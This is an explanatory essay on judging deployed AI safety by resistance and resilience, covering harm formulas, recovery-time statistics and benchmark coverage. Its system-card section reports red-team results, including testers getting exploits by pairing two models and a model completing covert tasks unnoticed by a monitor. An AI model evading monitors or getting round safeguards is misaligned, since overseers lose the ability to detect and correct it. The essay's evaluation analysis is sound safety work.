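# Resistance and resilience in judging the safety of deployed AI systems

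## What resistance and resilience mean

A deployed AI system can be safe because it rarely fails, or because the people who run it notice its failures, stop them and repair the damage before much harm follows. Resistance, which many engineers call robustness, is the ability to prevent failures or keep them from causing harm. Resilience is the ability to limit a failure that has happened, recover from it and adapt afterwards. A system can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

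Suppose two companies each run a customer-service chatbot. Testers send both chatbots the same 1,000 hostile prompts, and each gives a forbidden answer to 20. Both therefore have a 2% attack success rate (the share of hostile inputs that make a system do what it should refuse). Then users discover a new trick that makes either chatbot reveal other customers' addresses. The first company can withdraw its chatbot within an hour. The second needs a month, during which the chatbot can go on leaking addresses, because forty client firms have built it into their own websites and each has to switch it off separately. The attack success rate does not measure this difference in how long a leak can last.

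### The system and the claim

The model, the trained network that produces the text, is only one part of such a chatbot. Filters screen what users type and what the model answers. The model may also have tools, such as access to an order database or the ability to send e-mail. Staff write its instructions, watch the logs and deal with complaints, and users make requests that the developer may not have foreseen. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise ties the trustworthiness of an AI system to the behaviour of organisations, the decisions of the system's builders and the people who oversee it.

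This breadth probably matters more for resilience than for resistance. A tester can measure much of a chatbot's resistance with access only to the model and its filters. The second company's month of delay comes from its contracts and staffing, so no number of test prompts would reveal it.

A safety claim is a statement, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A safety case is a structured written argument that supports such a claim. The claim's scope depends on the definition of "safe". NIST uses a definition from an international standard, in which a safe system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Read literally, this is a definition of resistance, and it covers only the conditions that someone has defined. NIST's practical advice also includes real-time monitoring and the ability to shut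 down or modify a system that does not work as intended. But a company could satisfy the definition without stating how long a shutdown takes.

### Two meanings from ecology

AI researchers took the terms "resistance" and "resilience" from older fields. A teaching example from the University of Kentucky illustrates the basic difference by comparing a bar of steel with a rubber band. Bending the bar takes great force, so its resistance is high, but afterwards it stays bent, so its resilience is low. The rubber band breaks easily, but it returns to its original shape after any pull that doesn't break it.

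Ecologists have used these terms less consistently. Holling (1973) used "stability" for a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and counted a system as more stable the faster it returned and the less it fluctuated. He used "resilience" for persistence, the ability to absorb disturbance while the relationships between the system's populations stay the same. His main example was the spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canadian forests. The budworm is very rare for decades, but when a run of dry years coincides with mature stands of fir, predators can no longer control its numbers and it destroys much of the fir. The budworm population then collapses, spruce and birch can grow, and young fir comes up again. Holling counted six outbreaks since the early 1700s. He called the forest highly unstable and argued that this instability made it enormously resilient.

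The ecologist Stuart Pimm used "resilience" more narrowly in a 1984 review. *Navigating the complexity of ecological stability* (Donohue, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2016), which Pimm co-authored, restates his definitions. Resistance is the ratio of some quantity after a disturbance to its value before, and resilience is the speed of return to equilibrium. Pimm's "resilience" is thus close to what Holling had called "stability", and the budworm forest, which Holling considered highly resilient, would probably score badly on it.

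Pimm's version has the advantage that one can calculate with it. In the simplest model, a displacement from normal shrinks at a rate proportional to its size:

x(t) = x₀e^(−kt)

Here x₀ is the initial displacement and k the rate of recovery. The time until only a fraction f of the displacement remains is

T = ln(1/f) / k

With k at 0.5 per hour, a system is 90% recovered after about 4.6 hours. The size of the original shock, x₀, does not appear in the formula, so it does not affect this time.

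*Return times and resilience*, a paper that defends Holling's sense of "resilience", shows that this last result holds in general only for small displacements. A larger shock can push a system close to a boundary where return becomes very slow, and past that boundary the system does not return at all. The same caution seems right for AI. A company that restores its chatbot in 4.6 hours after a small drill has not shown that it could do so after a failure a thousand times larger.

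Holling also describes a 17-year grazing experiment in which trees had spread over grassland. Once the trees were large and dense enough to use up the moisture, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back, and someone had to remove trees as well. Stopping the cause of the damage and repairing the damage were separate tasks, as they are when a company switches off a chatbot that has leaked people's addresses but strangers still have them.

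Ecologists have often failed to keep these properties apart in practice. Donohue and colleagues surveyed 354 papers that measured ecological stability and found that 93% of the theoretical studies, and 85% of the experimental and observational ones, looked at only one aspect of it. They warn that combining several aspects into one number risks seriously underestimating the effects of a disturbance. The pattern recurs in *Geographic and thematic gaps in wildfire resilience research*, where only 21.9% of the reviewed papers defined resilience. Three quarters addressed resistance or recovery, and 20% addressed both.

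### Four senses in engineering

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that developed in the 2000s. Its researchers study how organisations such as hospitals and air traffic control centres cope with surprise. Erik Hollnagel, one of its founders, later used the name Safety-II for the idea that safety is the ability to make things go right under varying conditions.

In *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*, Woods (2015) called resilience "hyper-popular" and sorted its uses into four groups. Rebound is the return to normal after a shock. Robustness is the ability to absorb a wider range of disturbances without failing. Graceful extensibility is a system's ability to stretch when a surprise pushes it past its limits, where a brittle system would collapse. Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting to new surprises as conditions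 change over the years.

Woods's own work is mainly about graceful extensibility. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), he gives the example of emergency rooms, which find new resources and change their priorities when a mass-casualty event brings in more patients than they can normally handle. He adds that every system has limits, and that the people responsible for a system usually overestimate how far off those limits are.

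Woods's four senses of resilience do not all differ in the same respect. Robustness works before a failure and rebound works after it, but neither implies anything about whether someone saw the trouble coming. Graceful extensibility is by definition a response to surprise, but an emergency room that stretches its capacity may be preventing harm, recovering from it, or both.

### Two questions and four cells

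Writers on AI safety often combine these differences into one contrast, in which resistance means preventing known problems and resilience means recovering from novel ones. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this contrast explicitly for AI, and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky drew a similar one between anticipation and resilience much earlier. Communications engineers make a related distinction. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski, 2025) follows earlier work in calling a system resilient, rather than merely robust, if it can cope with unanticipated failures.

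The contrast combines two independent questions. One is whether the failure was known, meaning that someone had described it and could have tested for it before it occurred in use. The other is whether the safeguard prevents the failure or helps people recover from it. Official definitions extend prevention to unknown failures and recovery to known ones. NIST applies robustness, a form of prevention, to uses of an AI system "not initially anticipated". One entry in the NIST glossary of security terms, from a guide to contingency planning, defines resilience as the ability to adapt to and recover from "any known or unknown changes".

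Crossing the two questions gives four cells. The examples are invented.

| | Known failure mode | Novel failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Resistance** | A filter blocks an attack that the developer had on its list | Safety training also defeats an attack that nobody had listed |
| **Resilience** | Staff carry out a rehearsed rollback after a faulty update | Staff improvise a response to a failure that no plan covers |

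"Prevent the known, recover from the novel" covers only the top left and bottom right cells. It leaves out recovery from known problems and resistance to novel ones, both of which are useful. A rollback, which returns a model, setting or data store to an earlier version, is a fairly ordinary measure that an operator can prepare and staff can practise against a clock. Safety training that carries over to unlisted attacks is harder to demonstrate, but worth claiming if a developer has it.

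The boundaries between the cells are not sharp. Whether a failure is novel depends on whose tests and plans it is compared with, so an attack that security researchers published last year may still be novel to a company that never read about it. An outsider can check whether a failure was novel to a company if the company keeps dated test plans. Preparing for a known failure can also help with a novel one. If a chatbot starts leaking addresses after an update and nobody understands why, the rollback the company rehearsed may still stop the leak.

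Whether a safeguard counts as prevention or recovery depends on what is included in the system. Suppose a chatbot's model writes out a customer's address and an output filter deletes it before the user sees it. The model alone has failed, but the chatbot as a whole has resisted, because the error caused no harm. Two companies with identical software could report different failure rates if one counted every model error and the other counted only those that reached users, so a safety claim needs to state what counts as a failure and for which system.

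Developers also commonly train and score AI systems on averages, which can hide novel failures. Let D be a set of rare events with total probability ε, and let L be the loss, a number for how badly things go. Matthiesen and colleagues prove that D's contribution to the average loss, the integral of L over D, shrinks to zero as ε does. For example, an event with a loss of 1,000 and a probability of one in a million adds 0.001 to the average, so training that minimises the average will hardly prepare a system for it. At any given probability, a large enough loss can still dominate the average, but nobody can supply the probability, or the training examples, for an event that nobody has thought of. Matthiesen and colleagues had radio networks in mind, but the same arithmetic applies to a chatbot's average test score.

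### What official texts mean by "resilient"

"Resilient" has no settled meaning in the documents that AI developers work with. NIST defines it twice within two paragraphs. It first says that AI systems are resilient if they can "withstand unexpected adverse events", or if they can maintain their functions through change and degrade gracefully when necessary. It then defines resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". A system that never fails could satisfy the first definition even if its operator had no way to restore it after a failure, as the second requires. NIST is revising the framework that contains these definitions, so the wording may change.

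Definitions in the NIST glossary vary in the same way on a larger scale, because the glossary collects them from many documents. One entry defines resilience as the ability "to maintain required capability in the face of adversity", which is resistance or close to it. The contingency-planning entry is about adapting and recovering. Several others require a system both to keep operating under stress and to recover in good time. A separate entry for *operational resilience* includes the verb "resist" in its definition.

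European law leans towards treating resilience as the ability to withstand errors. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, headed "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". The phrase most naturally means that errors should not disrupt the system, so a provider who relied on that reading alone could call a system resilient without stating how long it takes to recover.

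The ambiguity affects how people design tests. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, helps organisations choose security measures. One entry in the guidance, *Misuse-Resilience Testing*, describes resilience testing as a way to find out how well a system can "withstand and recover from" failures. For ordinary software, it lists simulated incidents and automatic recovery. For large language models, the kind of model behind most chatbots, it recommends that the tester define what the model may and may not do, sort the inputs accordingly, judge the responses and score how well the model holds up under hostile prompts. All of these steps measure resistance. The entry separately recommends releasing new versions to a small group of users first, which would limit the harm from a bad version, but this does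 not affect the score.

One remedy is to keep "resilience" as the name for the whole and report its parts. *What do you mean, 'resilient'?*, a paper on natural systems, recommends measuring resistance and recovery together as parts of resilience. Reporting both measurements matters more than whether "resilience" names the whole or one part. The RAND score for language models would rate the two chatbots with the 2% failure rate as equally resilient, although one company needs an hour to withdraw its product and the other needs a month.

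## How harm depends on failure rate and recovery time

A company that can withdraw its chatbot in an hour may still be less safe than one that needs a month, if its chatbot fails more often or each failure does more harm before anyone can respond. Earthquake engineers and website operators have formulas that combine failure and recovery, but these mostly measure lost service, and an AI system can do a lot of harm while its service appears to run normally.

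### The timeline of one failure

Four moments matter in a failure: onset, detection, containment and restoration. Three intervals lie between them.

- Time to detect (D) runs from onset until someone able to act knows of the failure.
- Time to contain (C) runs from detection until the failure stops causing new harm.
- Time to restore (R) runs from containment until normal safe service is back.

Suppose a faulty update goes live at 9:00 on Monday and a chatbot starts leaking addresses. A customer complains on a public forum at 11:00, but nobody who can stop the leak hears of it until 15:00. Staff switch the chatbot off at 16:00, and a corrected version goes live at 16:00 on Wednesday. D is 6 hours, C is 1 hour and R is 48 hours. The complaint at 11:00 doesn't end D, because the people who saw it couldn't act.

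Companies often combine these intervals when they publish recovery times. Atlassian, which makes software for engineering teams, defines mean time to recovery as the average time from a system's failure until it is fully operational again. For this leak, that is 55 hours. The software company GitLab measures only until mitigation, according to its *Incident Metrics*, so its figure would leave out the last 48 hours. Either choice is defensible, but readers would learn very little from comparing two companies' figures without knowing when each company stops measuring.

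### Measures of lost service

The best-known picture of such a timeline comes from earthquake engineering. Bruneau and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, plotted the quality of a community's infrastructure, Q(t), on a scale from 0 to 100%. An earthquake at time t₀ makes the curve drop, and repairs bring it back to normal by time t₁. The loss of resilience is the area between normal and actual performance:

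Loss = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

If a water network suddenly loses 40% of its capacity and recovers along a straight line over 10 days, the loss over time forms a triangle with an area of ½ × 40 × 10 = 200 percentage-point days, equivalent to two full days without water. Stronger pipes reduce the initial loss and faster repairs shorten the recovery, so the area reflects both resistance and recovery. We can't tell from the area alone which of them a network lacks, because a 20% loss that takes 20 days to repair has the same area.

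Availability, the share of time that a system is working, is a simpler measure for systems that are either on or off:

Availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean time to restore)

Centreon's *Mean time to repair (MTTR)*, a glossary page from a maker of monitoring software, defines mean time between failures as total uptime divided by the number of failures, and mean time to repair as total downtime divided by the number of repairs. Availability is the mean time between failures divided by the sum of the two. If each failure needs one repair, the counts cancel and availability equals uptime divided by total time. A system that runs for 990 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to restore therefore has an availability of 99%, as does one that runs for 99 hours and takes one hour to restore.

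Neither measure fits the leaking chatbot. It answered customers as usual while leaking addresses from 9:00 to 16:00 on Monday, so an uptime monitor would record full performance for those seven hours. The monitor would then record zero performance for the 48 hours when the chatbot was switched off and did no harm. If an engineer redefined performance as *safe* service, the curve would drop at 9:00, but an hour of leaking addresses would still have the same weight as an hour of being switched off.

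### A formula for harm

Risk analysts start from consequences. As Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, explain, they take each accident scenario, multiply its probability by its consequence, and add up the results. Paglioni and colleagues object that neither risk nor reliability (the probability that a system does not fail) takes account of how the system responds to a failure. One can reply that a good response makes the consequence smaller, and so is in the formula already. But a single number for the consequence does not show how much of it depends on the response. Splitting it in two solves this:

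H = Σ λᵢ × [fᵢ + hᵢ × (Dᵢ + Cᵢ)]

H is the expected harm per year, and the sum runs over the types of failure, i. For each type, λᵢ is the number of failures per year, fᵢ is the harm fixed at onset, which no response can prevent, and hᵢ is the harm per hour until containment. Better resistance lowers λ, or sometimes f and h. Faster detection lowers D, and faster containment lowers C. If the Monday leak exposed 10 people per hour and did no harm at onset, it harmed 70 people.

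H leaves out time to restore because, by definition, the failure causes no new harm after containment. Customers still lose the service, and the operator should report that loss separately as the sum of λᵢ × Rᵢ, in hours per year. If the two were combined, staff who switched off a faulty chatbot at once and then spent two days repairing it carefully would look worse than staff who left it leaking for a day while they worked on a fix. Harm and lost service are harder to separate when people depend on the system. If a hospital switches off software that helps sort emergency patients and has no good substitute, some patients may be harmed before it is restored. H should include that harm too, preferably as a separate term, because the remedy is a backup rather than a faster shutdown.

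The formula also assumes that harm accumulates at a steady rate. Some failures get worse as they go on, as when a wrong entry in a database spreads to other records. If harm per hour rises in proportion to the time since the failure began, total harm rises with the square of the duration, so a 100-hour failure does 100 times as much harm as a 10-hour one.

### Two systems with equal harm

Consider two hypothetical systems that each harm 10 people per hour during a failure. System A fails twice a year, and its operator takes 100 hours to detect and contain each failure. System B fails 20 times a year, and its operator takes 10 hours each time. The table shows how many people each system harms per year, first from these known failures, then with 3 novel failures added, and then with 500 people also harmed at the start of every failure.

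| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures only | 2 × 100 × 10 = 2,000 | 20 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 |
| Plus 3 novel failures | 5 × 100 × 10 = 5,000 | 23 × 10 × 10 = 2,300 |
| Plus 500 harmed at each onset | 5,000 + 5 × 500 = 7,500 | 2,300 + 23 × 500 = 13,800 |

If we count only known failures, the two systems do equal harm. Their availability would also be the same, 97.7%, if hours of failure counted as downtime. But a buyer who looked only at failure rates would think A was ten times as safe as B, and one who looked only at response times would think B was ten times as safe as A.

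B has the advantage when failures are novel, because each one harms 1,000 people at A and only 100 at B. If B still had three novel failures a year, A would need to have only about one every three years to match B's total of 2,300. A's rate could be that low, since whatever makes it resistant to known failures might also stop some novel ones, but its record on known failures would not establish this.

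Assuming that each operator handles novel failures at its usual speed probably favors B. B's ten-hour recovery time may depend on rehearsed rollbacks, which might not help with a failure that nobody understands. In their model of radio networks, Matthiesen and colleagues assume that recovery from an unanticipated event requires significantly different actions from normal operation. B's advantage shrinks as its response to novel failures slows down, and disappears if B also needs 100 hours for each.

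The figure of three novel failures a year is also hard to justify in advance, because nobody can estimate the rate of a particular failure they haven't thought of. An operator can still count last year's failures that its test plans didn't cover, and use that count as a rough estimate for all novel failures together. A new model or a new group of users could make the estimate badly wrong.

Enough harm at onset reverses the ranking. The two systems do equal harm when each failure harms 150 people at onset, and above that A does less. At 500, B would do more harm than A even if its staff contained every failure instantly, because onset harm alone would come to 11,500 people, against A's total of 7,500.

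This reversal depends on the onset harm being irreversible. If the 500 people had paid a wrong charge and the company had refunded them in full the next day, most of the onset term would disappear and B would again do better. A leaked address is also irreversible, but a fast response to a leak still protects the people whose addresses have not yet leaked. Those who design safety claims need to decide how heavily irreversible harm should count against claims about recovery.

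Neither failure rate nor recovery time can substitute for the other, and an operator who improves one may worsen the other. Paglioni and colleagues describe this trade-off in engineering. Designers who aim for maximum reliability may optimise a system for normal operation and leave it brittle when something unexpected occurs. Making a system able to reroute and repair itself may add parts and complexity, which create new ways to fail.

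### Why average recovery times mislead

With a steady rate of harm, the formula needs only the long-run average of D + C for each type of failure. The mean recovery time from a year's incident log can be a very poor estimate of that average, though reporting it may seem reasonable and many operators do. In Google's *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum* (2026), a podcast episode recorded at a conference for reliability engineers, both guests complained that a keynote talk had just brought mean recovery time back as a metric.

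A few very long incidents account for much of the total time. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, gives an example in which half of all outages end within 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts 10 hours or more. Brooker fits a log-normal curve, a standard shape for data with a long right tail, and gets a mean of just over an hour. Customers experience a mean of around 6 hours, because more of them run into a long outage than a short one. If X is the length of an outage, the average length of the outage that a customer meets is

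E[X²] / E[X]

which is indeed about 6 hours here. Brooker's own formula divides this by two, which gives the time still to wait for a customer who arrives partway through, about 3 hours. On the same curve, the longest tenth of outages accounts for half of all outage time. Brooker therefore objects to trimmed means, which discard the extreme values. For a failure that harms people at a steady rate, a trimmed mean would leave out the incidents in which many of the victims came to harm.

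Long tails also make the mean very noisy. The standard deviation on Brooker's curve is about 2.1 times the mean, so the standard error of an average over n incidents is about 2.1/√n times the mean. That is 21% of the mean with 100 incidents and 65% with 10. In either case, a real improvement of 10% would be too small to distinguish from noise.

Davidovič (2021), an engineer at Google, used incident data from three companies to test whether mean recovery time reliably shows improvement. The simulation, described in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (site reliability engineering, the job of keeping large online services running), repeatedly drew incidents at random, applied an improvement that always shortened them, and compared their mean recovery time with that of incidents without the improvement. According to the results quoted in FireHydrant's *What are MTTx metrics good for*, the mean still got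 worse in 38% of the runs for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third. The Chief I/O, which republished the article, also reports that the chance of seeing an improvement of at least 15 minutes was 49% for the first company and 50% for the second.

Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, lists 173 incidents in 2019 for the first of these companies, 103 for the second and 609 for the third. Few operators would have even that many serious AI failures to average. Davidovič concluded that mean recovery times are "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis".

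Courtney Nash found the same pattern in a much more varied collection, the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which she started at the software company Verica. The first VOID report, in 2021, covered 1,803 public incident reports from 598 organisations, according to ITOps Times, and concluded that the mean represents such skewed durations poorly. The database later grew to more than 10,000 reports. *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* describes a simulation in which Nash shortened every duration in one group by 10%, left a control group unchanged and repeatedly compared their means. Many runs showed recovery getting slower, and many others overstated the improvement. The estimates came close to 10% only for a company with thousands of incidents, and even there some runs showed slower recovery.

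The simulations concern small improvements, though, and the critique is weaker for large differences. Suppose incident durations at two operators followed curves as spread out as Brooker's, with medians of 100 and 10 hours. A single incident from each would then rank the operators correctly about nine times in ten. A handful of incidents could thus support a claim that one company responds within hours and another within weeks, but not a claim that response times improved by 10% since last year.

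Verica reported in 2022 that duration and severity were not correlated in the VOID data. Colette Alexander likewise said on the podcast that a three-week incident may hardly matter to a business while a 10-minute one does serious damage. Multiplying an average duration by an average rate of harm can therefore give a very wrong estimate of the harm per failure. For example, a failure that harms 600 people per hour for 10 minutes harms 100 people, and one that harms one person every 10 hours for three weeks harms about 50. The average is about 75 people per failure, but multiplying the average duration by the average rate gives more than 75,000. This is why the harm formula treats each type of failure separately, and why an operator should record harm for each incident where it can.

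Logged recovery times also leave out incidents that nobody has found yet. OWASP SAMM's *Incident Management*, part of a guide to software security, notes that organisations have often detected security incidents months or even years after the initial breach, and that significant damage can occur in the meantime. Suppose a company resolves nine failures in 10 hours each, while a tenth has been running unnoticed for 2,000 hours. The logged mean is 10 hours, but the mean over all ten is already 209. Worse detection can therefore lower the reported mean, at least until someone finds the missing failure.

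Even for closed incidents, the recorded durations are less exact than they look. Nash points out that someone has to decide when an incident started and stopped, that some companies automate this and others don't, and that a careless record can even produce a negative duration. If managers reward a low average duration, staff have a reason to record late starts and early stops, or to log many trivial incidents that end quickly. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck warn that mean recovery time and raw incident counts create "spurious insights and perverse incentives" when incidents are rare.

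### What to report instead

An operator can publish the full distributions of D and C, including cases that are still open. Medical researchers handle unfinished cases, such as patients still alive at the end of a trial, with a Kaplan–Meier curve. It estimates the share of cases still going on after any given time, and treats an unfinished case as one that has lasted *at least* as long as it has so far. For an AI system, the curve would show what share of failures were still doing harm after an hour, a day or a month.

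When there are few incidents, plain counts work nearly as well. An operator might report 23 known incidents this year, of which staff contained 14 within an hour of onset, 6 more within ten hours and 2 after that, while one is still open after 40 days. A mean over closed incidents would omit the open one, which has already lasted almost nine times as long as the other 22 combined, even if those averaged 5 hours each.

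GitLab publishes similar figures for its software service: the share of incidents mitigated within 30 minutes and the number that took more than 60. It also aims to detect over 80% of its most serious incidents before the first customer reports them. An incident counts towards that target only if an automatic alert fired by the time the incident record was opened. If staff declare an incident by hand and link an alert to it afterwards, it does not count, which makes the figure harder to inflate. An incident of 61 minutes and one of 61 days both count once in the "over 60 minutes" group, so the longest cases need individual descriptions of the harm done and why each took so long. Novel failures also need individual descriptions, since three a year are too few for any useful statistic.

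Any such record omits failures that no one has found yet. When an operator discovers a failure that began in an earlier year, it can at least revise the old figures and state how many of its cases were discovered late. Many late discoveries would suggest that more failures are still hidden.

Nash would go further and replace averages with detailed studies of incidents, including how many people and teams were involved, what customers noticed, and which near misses occurred. One of her examples is a near miss at GitLab. An engineer noticed that a database server in a test environment could not reconnect after a restart. The team then learned that the live service was using an expired certificate, that nobody still had the key needed to replace it, and that any interruption of the existing connections would have made the servers reject all new ones. Because no outage occurred, there was no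 recovery time to record, and the episode would not appear in any distribution of durations. Such studies don't yield an estimate of yearly harm, and outsiders would find it hard to use them to compare two companies. They are probably most useful alongside the counts, as evidence about failures that have not yet done any harm.

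## What prevention metrics can and cannot show

Most published safety scores estimate how often a system fails during a test. They are evidence about λ, the failure rate in the harm formula, but rarely about how long anyone would take to notice or stop a failure. Even estimates of λ need some care, because the inputs that users and attackers choose after deployment may differ from those the testers chose.

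### How testers compute the scores

The attack success rate depends on what counts as one attempt. If each prompt succeeds 2% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 100 prompts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A tester could therefore report either 2% or 87% for the same system, depending on whether they count prompts or attackers.

The attack success rate also depends on what counts as success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used methods for deciding whether a jailbreak, an input meant to get round a model's safeguards, has worked. The methods define success differently, so the same response to the same attack can be a success under one and a failure under another. This makes attack success rates hard to compare unless the same method produced them.

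The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that declined everything would score 100%, so developers often also publish an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declines.

A violation rate is the share of responses that break the developer's content rules. A developer can compare versions of a model by measuring this rate on a fixed set of prompts. But testers tend to pick difficult prompts, so the rate is a poor estimate of how often violations occur in ordinary use. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, an older model, OpenAI instead used prompts representative of real conversations. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, even without any other safeguard, which leaves about 466 violations per million.

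*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes the simpler correction of multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 19.4% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, requests for sexual content were over 100 times as common. The estimated exposure is therefore about 1 unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 queries, against 1,150 for sexual content. Yu and colleagues warn that the collection is not a fair sample of all use. The correction also leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may do far more damage than many about sexual content.

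Some developers also report how many hours experts needed to break a safeguard, or how many they spent without success. Both figures measure how long the attackers worked, not how long the developer took to restore the safeguard. A safeguard that takes experts 200 hours to break could still stay broken for a month.

### One system card in the grid

AI companies publish most of these scores in system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1, the version for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released a successor in November, but the scores are still a good sample of what a large developer measures. The table places some of them in the four-cell grid of resistance and resilience, known and novel.

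| Measurement | Result | Place in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, in 16 policy areas and seven languages | 94.67% harmless responses from the model alone, 99.53% on claude.ai | Resistance, known |
| Fable's filters on examples of harmful cyber requests | Top of the scale | Resistance, known |
| 74 hours of attack by outside experts | No complete exploit from Fable alone | Resistance, partly novel |
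| Automated attacker with 100 harmful queries | No useful answers | Resistance, partly novel |
| Covert tasks attempted while another model monitors | 22% completed unnoticed, or 13.9% with reasoning switched on | Resilience (detection), known |
| Monitoring of Anthropic's own use | Workarounds of safeguards in under 0.01% of monitored completions | Resilience (detection), partly novel |

The over-refusal rates, 0% for the model alone and 0.34% on claude.ai, fit none of the cells. They measure a cost of resistance.

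The two results for single harmful requests differ because claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, gives the model standing safety instructions. The same model's failure rate is 5.33% without those instructions and 0.47% with them. Neither figure describes the full product, since Anthropic ran both tests without its additional production filters. The grading was also deliberately strict. In some cases the model refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, and Anthropic counted these responses as failures. If Anthropic had measured only refusals, they could have counted as successes.

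The expert attacks only partly tested the safeguards against novel failures. Testers at Trajectory Labs, a contractor, could invent new ways past the safeguards, but each task was to reproduce an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability, so even a new attack aimed at a harm already on Anthropic's list. The result also depends on what counts as the system. In four sessions, the testers obtained a working exploit with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic's policy allowed the requests that Fable had answered, and the second model supplied the critical steps. It is accurate to say that Fable alone produced no complete exploit, but if the test had measured what an attacker could achieve with Fable and other available tools, those four sessions would have counted as successes.

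The monitoring results are closer to measuring resilience, because a failure has to be noticed before anyone can respond to it. But they don't show how long detection took. The 22% is the share of covert tasks that the model completed without the monitor detecting them, and it would be the same whether the monitor raised its alarms after a second or a week. The figure of under 0.01% counts only the workarounds that monitoring caught, so it doesn't show how many were missed.

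### What 210 benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a standard test that lets people compare models. Yu and colleagues searched machine-learning, language-processing and fairness conferences, along with preprints, for papers whose title or abstract combined "benchmark" with a word such as "safety", "bias" or "adversarial". They read the benchmarks in batches and coded each one's risks and metrics. After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 added no new patterns, but the team continued to 210 to make sure. A second author checked the coding of each benchmark.

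They sorted the benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it.

| Class of risk | What the benchmarks test | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Known risks with set triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks | 170 (81%) |
| Known unknowns | New instances of risks that people already expect | 33 (16%) |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented elsewhere but usually missing from safety tests, such as inputs unlike the training data | 5 (2%) |
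| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody had anticipated | 2 (1%) |

Of the 210 safety benchmarks, 166 (79%) used a pass or fail rate as their main or only metric. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the counts as indicative. Stopping when no new patterns appear is a sensible way to find the kinds of shortcoming that exist, but it doesn't produce a random sample, so the share among all safety benchmarks could differ somewhat from 81%. Only a very large error would overturn the main finding.

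The review sorts benchmarks by known and unknown risk, which readers could easily mistake for a division between prevention and recovery. The 81% is not the share of benchmarks that measure resistance. For example, a test of whether an AI agent can repair a deleted database measures recovery, but it would count as a known known if its designers chose the damage in advance. Readers also can't work out from these four counts how many benchmarks measure recovery. The search may have excluded some that do, because its terms did not include words such as "recovery", "incident" or "rollback".

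In 143 of the review's 210 benchmarks (68%), the model receives a single isolated prompt and gives a single response. The test ends with that response, so there is no time to notice, contain or repair a failure. Such a benchmark could test a skill needed for recovery, such as recognising a harmful output, but it can't measure how long recovery takes. Most of the 210 therefore probably measure resistance at best, though the exact share is unknown.

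### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each input, and the inputs are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up.

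Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran the automated attacker in Anthropic's card. The attacker obtained no useful answers to 100 harmful queries, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3%. To support a claim of fewer than one failure per million requests, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

The same arithmetic applies to expert hours. If breaks occurred at a constant rate, 74 hours without one would still be compatible with a rate as high as 3/74 per hour, or about one break every 25 hours. But the rate probably isn't constant, because testers learn as they go.

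Independence is often the first assumption to fail. If 6,000 test prompts are variations on 50 requests, and the model treats every variation of a request alike, the tester has effectively run 50 trials, and the bound is 6% rather than 0.05%. Even when trials are independent, the bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Gray Swan's 100 queries bound the rate for similar queries from a similar attacker, but they don't support any particular figure for a more skilled one.

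### The chance that the next failure is new

The 3/n bound treats all failures alike. For resilience, a developer would also like to know how many future failures will be of a kind that nobody has planned for. I. J. Good published a suitable method in 1953, and *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses it to estimate how likely the next item in a sample is to be new. For failures, the Good–Turing estimate is

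P(next failure is of an unseen type) ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (all failures seen)

Suppose a developer has recorded 200 failures and sorted them into types, 30 of which have occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 30/200, or 15%, because each of those 30 failures would have been of a new type to someone who had seen only the other 199.

An operator that has 20 failures a year and estimates that 15% will be of unseen types should expect about three such failures a year, at least until it has seen more. This estimates the novel part of λ. If the 200 failures came from 10,000 sessions, the chance that the next *session* produces a new type of failure is 30/10,000, or 0.3%.

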